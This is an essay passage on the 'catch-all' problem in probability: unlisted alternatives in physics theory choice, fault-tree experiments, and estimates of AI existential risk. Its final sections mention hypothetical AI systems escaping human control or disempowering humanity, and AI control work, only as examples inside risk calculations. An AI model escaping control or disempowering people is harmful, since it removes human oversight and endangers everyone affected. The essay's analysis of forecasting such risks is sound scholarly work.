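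Dawid and Wells start from four hypotheses: supersymmetry alone, grand unification alone, both, and neither. Grand unification is the idea that three of the fundamental forces are aspects of a single force. The four hypotheses cover every possibility, but only because "neither" is a catch-all. Dawid and Wells take the likelihoods for "neither" from the Standard Model and then allow for unknown theories separately. For each striking piece of evidence that supersymmetry or grand unification would explain, they add a hypothesis U, which says that some other theory explains it. Combining these with the original four gives 128 theories.

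One piece of evidence is that the strengths of the three forces, extrapolated to very high energies, converge on nearly the same value. Dawid and Wells give this a probability of 1 if supersymmetry and grand unification are both true and 0.001 on the bare Standard Model. A physicist whom they call neutral gives U a prior of 0.025, so on the hypothesis that neither is true the probability of the evidence is

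$$P(E \mid \text{neither}) = 0.025 \times 1 + 0.975 \times 0.001 \approx 0.026$$

This is about 26 times what it would be without U. The factor of 1 needs no estimate, because U is by definition a theory that explains the evidence. We therefore don't have to estimate how probable the evidence is on an unspecified alternative, but we still have to estimate how probable it is that an alternative that explains the evidence exists.

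Dawid and Wells choose 0.025 because it is also the prior that they would give a coherent theory with no support yet, on the view that about one in 40 such theories proves viable. They present this as a reasonable reading of experience in physics and do not derive it from a count of theories. An optimist about theory-building gives an unknown explanation half that prior, and a pessimist gives it double. The results are:

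| Physicist | Prior for each main unknown explanation | Credence in supersymmetry before the LHC | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.0125 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Neutral | 0.025 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Pessimist | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The optimist and the neutral physicist both start with a credence of 0.1 in supersymmetry, while the pessimist starts at 0.05. The three also differ in how much they trust fine-tuning arguments, so the table does not isolate the effect of the unknown explanations.

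The neutral physicist still gives supersymmetry a credence of 0.54 after the LHC failed to find it, partly because it fits well with grand unification, which has strong support in the model, and because it predicted a light Higgs boson, which the LHC did find. But the credence also depends on giving unknown explanations low priors. Two of these are unknown explanations of the converging forces and of the way the known particles fit the patterns of a grand unified theory. If the physicist raised their priors from 0.025 to 0.25 and left the rest of the model unchanged, the credence after the LHC would be about 0.17. A reader persuaded by Stanford might consider 0.25 a low prior.

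Dawid and Wells draw a more robust lesson about very large numbers from supersymmetry, which physicists have often found attractive because it would explain what otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence between energy scales. If there is at least a 1% chance that an unknown theory explains the coincidence, then the probability of the coincidence without supersymmetry is at least 0.01, and the coincidence can favour supersymmetry by at most 100 to one. It then hardly matters whether the probability of the coincidence without any explanation is one in 10<sup>4</sup> or one in 10<sup>16</sup>.

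### How people judge "all other problems"

Scientists must choose numbers like 0.025 by judgement, and psychologists have tested how well people make a simpler judgement of this kind. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, to estimate the risks of technologies such as nuclear power that have no long accident record. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a branch is missing. They published the experiment in *Fault trees* (1978) and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a paper on risk perception.

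In one experiment, three groups of college students saw fault trees for a car that fails to start. The first group's tree had six named branches: battery, fuel, ignition, starting system, other engine problems, and mischief. The second group's tree left out the starting system, ignition, and mischief, and the third group's left out the battery, fuel, and other engine problems. Every tree also had a branch called "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything. The students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

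Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to starting, ignition and mischief together. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they gave it only about twice 7.8%. Less than a quarter of the missing share went to that category, and the rest went to the three remaining branches. A second study replicated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students.

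Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three possible reasons for this, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and count an ignition fault under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes, which would often be sensible (credibility). Only availability is a failure of imagination. Russo and Kolzow designed their experiment to isolate it by varying the credibility of the cover story and separately recording which causes people could produce.

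Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

where s is the support that a person finds for each description. Replacing a general description with a list of its parts usually increases its support. "Death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" seems more probable than "death in an accident", though the two cover the same deaths.

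Suppose a favoured hypothesis has a support of 4 and three rivals have a support of 2 each when named. The favoured hypothesis then has a judged probability of 4/10, or 0.4. If "something else" replaces the three names and people think of only 3 units of support for it, that probability rises to 4/7, or about 0.57, without any new evidence. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that listing the parts of the alternative lowers the judged probability of the favoured hypothesis. They also found that the judged probabilities of several rivals tend to add up to more than 1. This excess is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, although the fault-tree students judged frequencies and still made large errors.

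This suggests that people who leave the catch-all as a vague remainder will tend to give it too little probability, which lends some support to Shimony's advice to reserve a substantial prior for it. But the size of the error does not carry over to science. An ignition fault is a familiar cause that was missing from a diagram, and comparison with the full tree showed how much probability the students had overlooked. Nobody can draw the full tree for theories of matter, so a physicist cannot correct the error as a mechanic can, by listing what "something else" contains. The experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent with one another, but it did not compare anyone's answers with real breakdowns, so the students who saw the full tree may have been wrong too.

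Slovic and colleagues describe other experiments in which the questions do have right answers. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some unknown quantity, they leave a 2% chance for everything outside it. In studies of many kinds of people and quantities, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside the range. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range intended to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

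## The catch-all problem in probability estimates of AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, so anyone who puts a probability on one usually reasons from scenarios instead of past cases. One imagines the ways AI might develop, judges how probable each is, and judges how likely each is to end in catastrophe. Let C be the catastrophe, S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>n</sub> the listed scenarios, no two of which can both happen, and U the hypothesis that none of them happens. Then

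$$P(C) = P(S_1)\,P(C \mid S_1) + \dots + P(S_n)\,P(C \mid S_n) + P(U)\,P(C \mid U)$$

This sum has the same form as the denominator of Bayes's theorem, with the catastrophe in place of the evidence. U is the catch-all, and P(C | U) is the risk of catastrophe in a future that nobody has described. This risk corresponds to the likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all, which Salmon called intractable.

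Suppose an analyst lists two scenarios. In one, companies gradually hand most of their decisions to AI systems. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.4 and a 0.2 risk of catastrophe if it happens. In the other, AI progress stalls for decades, and the analyst gives this a probability of 0.3 and a risk of 0.05. Together they contribute 0.08 + 0.015 = 0.095 to the overall probability of catastrophe. The remaining 0.3 belongs to unlisted scenarios, so the overall probability could be anywhere from 0.095, if none of those would lead to catastrophe, to 0.395, if all of them would.

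An analyst can easily hide this range by accident. Stopping at 0.095 assumes that unlisted futures carry no risk. Dropping them and rescaling the rest gives 0.095/0.7, or about 0.136, which assumes that unlisted futures are on average as dangerous as the listed ones. The catch-all's probability of 0.3 is also a guess, and the fault-tree experiment suggests that people tend to guess too low. If it should be 0.5 and the probabilities of the listed scenarios shrink in proportion, the range widens to between 0.068 and 0.568.

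The difficulty remains even when the categories cover everything. "AI systems escape human control" and "they do not" cover every case, but the analyst must still estimate how probable catastrophe is across every kind of escape, including kinds that nobody has imagined. DiGiovanni (2025) points out in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that exhaustive categories need catch-alls of their own.

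### Putting a number on the unknown part

Before AI dominated discussions of catastrophic risk, some physicists had to answer fears that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used that debate to show what is missing from a reassuring calculation. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Write C for the catastrophe, as before, and A for the claim that the argument is sound:

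$$P(C) = P(A)\,P(C \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(C \mid \neg A)$$

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues found some evidence about how often arguments fail. According to one statistical model of biomedical publishing, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. To make soundness easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues also split it into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculation is correct.

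They had nothing comparable for P(C | ¬A), which they considered even harder to evaluate, so their figure of one in a thousand is a supposition. This does little harm in their example, because when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any value for P(C | ¬A) raises the total.

Estimates of AI risk are usually much higher, and Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters little in such cases, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. But that assumes the argument behind the estimate is almost certainly sound. If an argument puts the risk from AI at 10% and has a 30% chance of being unsound, the total risk lies between 7% and 37%. A second, independent argument can narrow this range, because if each has a 30% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is only 9%. Arguments about AI risk seldom look independent, because many share assumptions about what very capable systems would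 do.

Toby Ord later gave unforeseen dangers their own entry in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term survival. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, including one in ten for AI that does not share human values and one in thirty for unforeseen risks from human activity. An explicit entry is better than none, but one in thirty is the product P(U)P(C | U), and its factors cannot be recovered from it. There could be a one in three chance that some unforeseen danger arises and a one in ten chance that it then causes a catastrophe, or the chances could be one in fifteen and one in two. The entry also leaves out unforeseen ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, which are included in the one in ten.

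### The disputed credences

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) discuss the most elaborate attempt to collect estimates of AI risk that they could find. It was a months-long tournament in 2022 in which participants tried to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%.

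People often confuse these forecasts of catastrophe with forecasts of AI's arrival. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that number because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In the scenario sum, an arrival forecast helps determine how probable a scenario is, but not how dangerous it is, so someone can be nearly certain that very capable AI is coming and still think catastrophe improbable.

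People also mean different things by catastrophe. *Varieties of doom* gives a personal "p(doom)", slang for a credence in AI catastrophe, of 12%, but argues that "doom" lumps several outcomes together. Two people who both say 12% disagree if one counts only extinction and the other also counts a future that people survive to see but do not control.

### No past cases, and no model

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify any of these figures to a sceptic. Insurers can point to a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor reference classes for AI risk, because we can't infer from them whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid causing human extinction, but they can use physics to extrapolate from thousands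 of small impacts. Forecasters of AI risk have neither similar past cases nor such a theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that their estimates are guesses.

Others make similar complaints. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a minuscule risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply to current technology, not the systems that worry people. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and criticised the speculative calculations they found.

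This is different from the catch-all argument, because a forecaster might have a complete list of scenarios but no past cases from which to estimate their probabilities, or good statistics on the listed scenarios but no idea what is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor use the catch-all argument in one passage, about forecasters who try to allow for their own errors. They write that forecasters cannot use a model to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, or how large the risk is if it is wrong. These quantities are P(¬A) and P(C | ¬A) in the formula from *Probing the Improbable*. The claim about P(¬A) seems too strong, since retraction rates and past modelling failures give some evidence of how often models fail, but the claim about P(C | ¬A) is much harder to rebut.

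A common reply is that anyone who has to act cannot avoid assigning odds, at least implicitly. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in a series of 2014 essays on Knightian uncertainty, which supposedly cannot be given a probability. He argued that people have to choose something, and their choice will treat some risks as worth taking and others as not. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch without data from large statistical trials. When doing nothing also has consequences, rough and contested expert judgements are all that anyone has.

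The reply shows that a choice commits you to a view about the risk, but often only to whether it is above or below some threshold. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. It is worth taking if the risk exceeds 5%, and the whole range in the two-scenario example, from 9.5% to 39.5%, lies above that. The analyst can therefore decide without estimating the catch-all's risk. If the precaution costs 20, the threshold is 20%, which falls inside the range, so the decision depends on the catch-all's risk, and having to decide doesn't provide an estimate of it.

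Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this, because they object to governments using these particular estimates, not in principle to probabilities for unique events. A private company may act on a hunch, but they think a state that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons they could not reasonably reject. Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy too.

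The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. The second claim is a weakness on the essay's own terms, because it is a probability judgement about the same unprecedented event. In a comment below the essay, Aryeh Englander asked what supports this claim if the forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

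### Which way the missing scenarios point

Englander's comment raises the question of whether unlisted scenarios make catastrophe more or less probable. In the two-scenario example, including them raises the rescaled estimate of 0.136 if their average risk is above that figure and lowers it if their average risk is below it. A very low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, and the reverse is true of a very high one.

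The forecaster Nuño Sempere applies this to high estimates. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he explains why he distrusts figures such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, although he considers the risk important and puts his own credence at around 10%. He argues that the higher a probability gets, the more unknown unknowns should pull it back towards 50%. This is a sound warning against an estimate of 96%, but unknown unknowns give no particular reason to move towards 50%. Extinction is one specific outcome, and a future doesn't have an even chance of ending in it just because nobody listed that future in advance.

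Sempere's better argument is that a small and clever community has spent years looking for ways AI could go badly, and he sees no community that has spent comparable effort on counterarguments. If so, the missing scenarios are disproportionately ones that turn out well, which is a reason to give P(C | U) a lower value than the listed scenarios suggest. Unusually for a catch-all argument, this gives a reason to expect the catch-all to contain one kind of scenario more than another. The effect should weaken as a field matures and critics join it. There is also a bias in the other direction, since a system more capable than people might find ways of doing harm that people could not list beforehand.

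In another essay, *Just-in-time Bayesianism*, Sempere (2023) suggests calculating with a few hypotheses until they predict badly, then searching for more and redoing the calculation, much as open-minded Bayesians do. He gives the example of someone who considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands tails two thirds of the time or one third. If half the tosses come up tails, this person ends up undecided between two false hypotheses. Sempere admits that his method doesn't explain where new hypotheses come from.

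A bad prediction about a coin does no harm, but the first clear failure of the listed hypotheses about AI might be the catastrophe. Sempere thinks the method might leave time to react if the chance of an event rises continuously before it happens, so the method's value for AI depends on whether there would be warning signs.

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, critics of long-range forecasting who draw on Karl Popper, object more broadly that the future depends on what people will discover, and nobody can predict the content of a discovery without already having made it. On this view, the list of scenarios must be incomplete, however hard forecasters work on it. This is close to the catch-all argument, and it seems right that forecasters can't predict what U contains. That doesn't mean U can't have a probability, as de Canson's example of someone given a wrapped book showed. The objection applies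 equally to discoveries that would make AI safe and those that would make it dangerous, so it doesn't support low estimates in particular.

### Unawareness and the far future

The catch-all is a bigger problem when estimating how much good an action will do. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter especially in moral decisions, often defend work on AI risk by its expected value. This is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The catch-all again contributes the last term, but its probability now multiplies a value instead of a risk. In the two-scenario example, the catch-all could add at most 0.3 to the probability of catastrophe, because no risk exceeds 1. The value of an unlisted future has no such limit and can be positive or negative.

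The philosopher Joe Roussos raised the problem in a 2021 talk, *Unawareness for Longtermists*, arguing that we are probably unaware of the most important long-run effects of our actions. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of longtermism, suggest giving the catch-all a probability and a value like any other possibility. Roussos objects that they do not say how to choose that value.

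DiGiovanni names the catch-all and uses it to argue for suspending judgement. He represents a person's beliefs as an imprecise probability, which is a set of probability functions, and counts one action as better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. His example is work on AI control, meaning methods for stopping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. This work might reduce the probability that AI systems disempower humanity and colonise space by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1 point, for instance by making AI companies complacent. The probability of the catch-all, which covers everything unlisted, might fall by 2.1 points or rise by 2.6. DiGiovanni says that he made these figures up, and that their arbitrariness is the point, because nothing justifies narrower ranges. With ranges like these, control work has a higher expected value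 than doing nothing on some functions and a lower one on others.

DiGiovanni thinks we cannot assume that the unknown effects cancel out. The stronger reason given is that our interests, reading and social circles filter the possibilities we hear about, so we have grounds for suspecting bias in both directions and no way to weigh them. DiGiovanni also argues that discovering a new way for your project to backfire should change your view of what else you have missed, by an unclear amount. This argument is weaker because a belief can be balanced now and still change with the next discovery. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails will change her mind after one toss, but her starting point was still reasonable.

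Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the ranges are so wide. DiGiovanni quotes them as saying that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. He answers that they underestimate how easily such efforts could do harm.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* takes the pragmatic view that if the argument is right, there is no good reason to choose any action over another, so we may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni replies that impartial concern for all consequences is not the only reason to act. If it gives no guidance, honesty and compassion still do, and so does the wish not to be killed by an AI system. Someone with that wish still has to ask whether control work might backfire, but doesn't need a view about space colonisation or the value of the far future.

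### What a track record covers

Defenders of numerical forecasts can point to a tournament sponsored by US intelligence, in which volunteers recruited by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues beat the official control group by 60% in the first year. The best 2% became the first superforecasters. If superforecasters also estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, their record might be a reason to take their estimates seriously even when they can't explain their reasoning.

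Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI risk, and they also raise a statistical problem. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, the accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring her.

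That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores alike, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough, still far more than anyone answers. Cruder errors take far fewer questions to detect. About a thousand shared questions would be enough to identify a forecaster who never went below 10%. So we can't use track records to settle whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a million, but we can use them to detect a habit of saying 10% about things that almost never happen.

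A forecaster's track record can be evidence about unlisted possibilities when a question lists every outcome but not every cause. "Will this government fall by December?" has only two possible answers, but the government may fall because of a scandal that no forecaster imagined. Someone who scores well on hundreds of such questions must be allowing about the right amount for unforeseen causes, at least in familiar politics over a few months. Critics tend to overlook this evidence of skill with a catch-all. How far it extends to AI depends on whether surprises are about as common and as serious there, which we cannot learn from the track record.

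A forecaster's track record doesn't help when nobody has asked about the outcome that matters. *Superforecasters aren't real* gives the example of an investor who wants to know the geopolitical risks of owning shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Even a perfect oracle that put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2028 at 14% would not be enough, because China might blockade the island instead. The investor can also ask about a blockade, and then about a blockade of only the materials TSMC needs, but somebody has to think of each question before the oracle can answer it. Forecasting sites score only the questions people ask, so forecasters lose no points for overlooking an outcome that nobody asked about.

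Organisers could test part of this skill by having forecasters write their own lists of outcomes, with a probability for "none of these", and counting how often that option comes true. After enough questions, they would know whether forecasters assign too little probability to the catch-all. To learn how often the unlisted outcomes were disastrous, they would need many disasters that nobody had listed.
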